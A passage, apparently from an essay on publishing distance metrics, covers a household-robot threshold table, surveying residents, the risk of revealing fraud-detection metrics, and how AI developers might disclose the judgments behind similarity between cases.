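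| Threshold | £300 in total | managers, after customers complained that a lower limit left rooms untidy |

The range of answers matters as much as the median because it shows that some residents consider a moved object serious. A blind resident could point out that the list of features doesn't distinguish a cane from a cushion. The report should also state who was not asked, such as visitors and children.

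Publishing a distance metric in full isn't always wise. If a card company publishes the metric it uses to spot unusual payments, thieves can work out how to make their payments look ordinary. The company could show the details to a regulator and publish only who made each choice and how.

Developers can't reduce a distance inside a neural network to a short list of weights, but they could publish the questions they asked, who answered them and how much the answers differed. They could also list the distances between some pairs of cases that people care about, such as a question about a drug's side effects and a request for help selling the drug.
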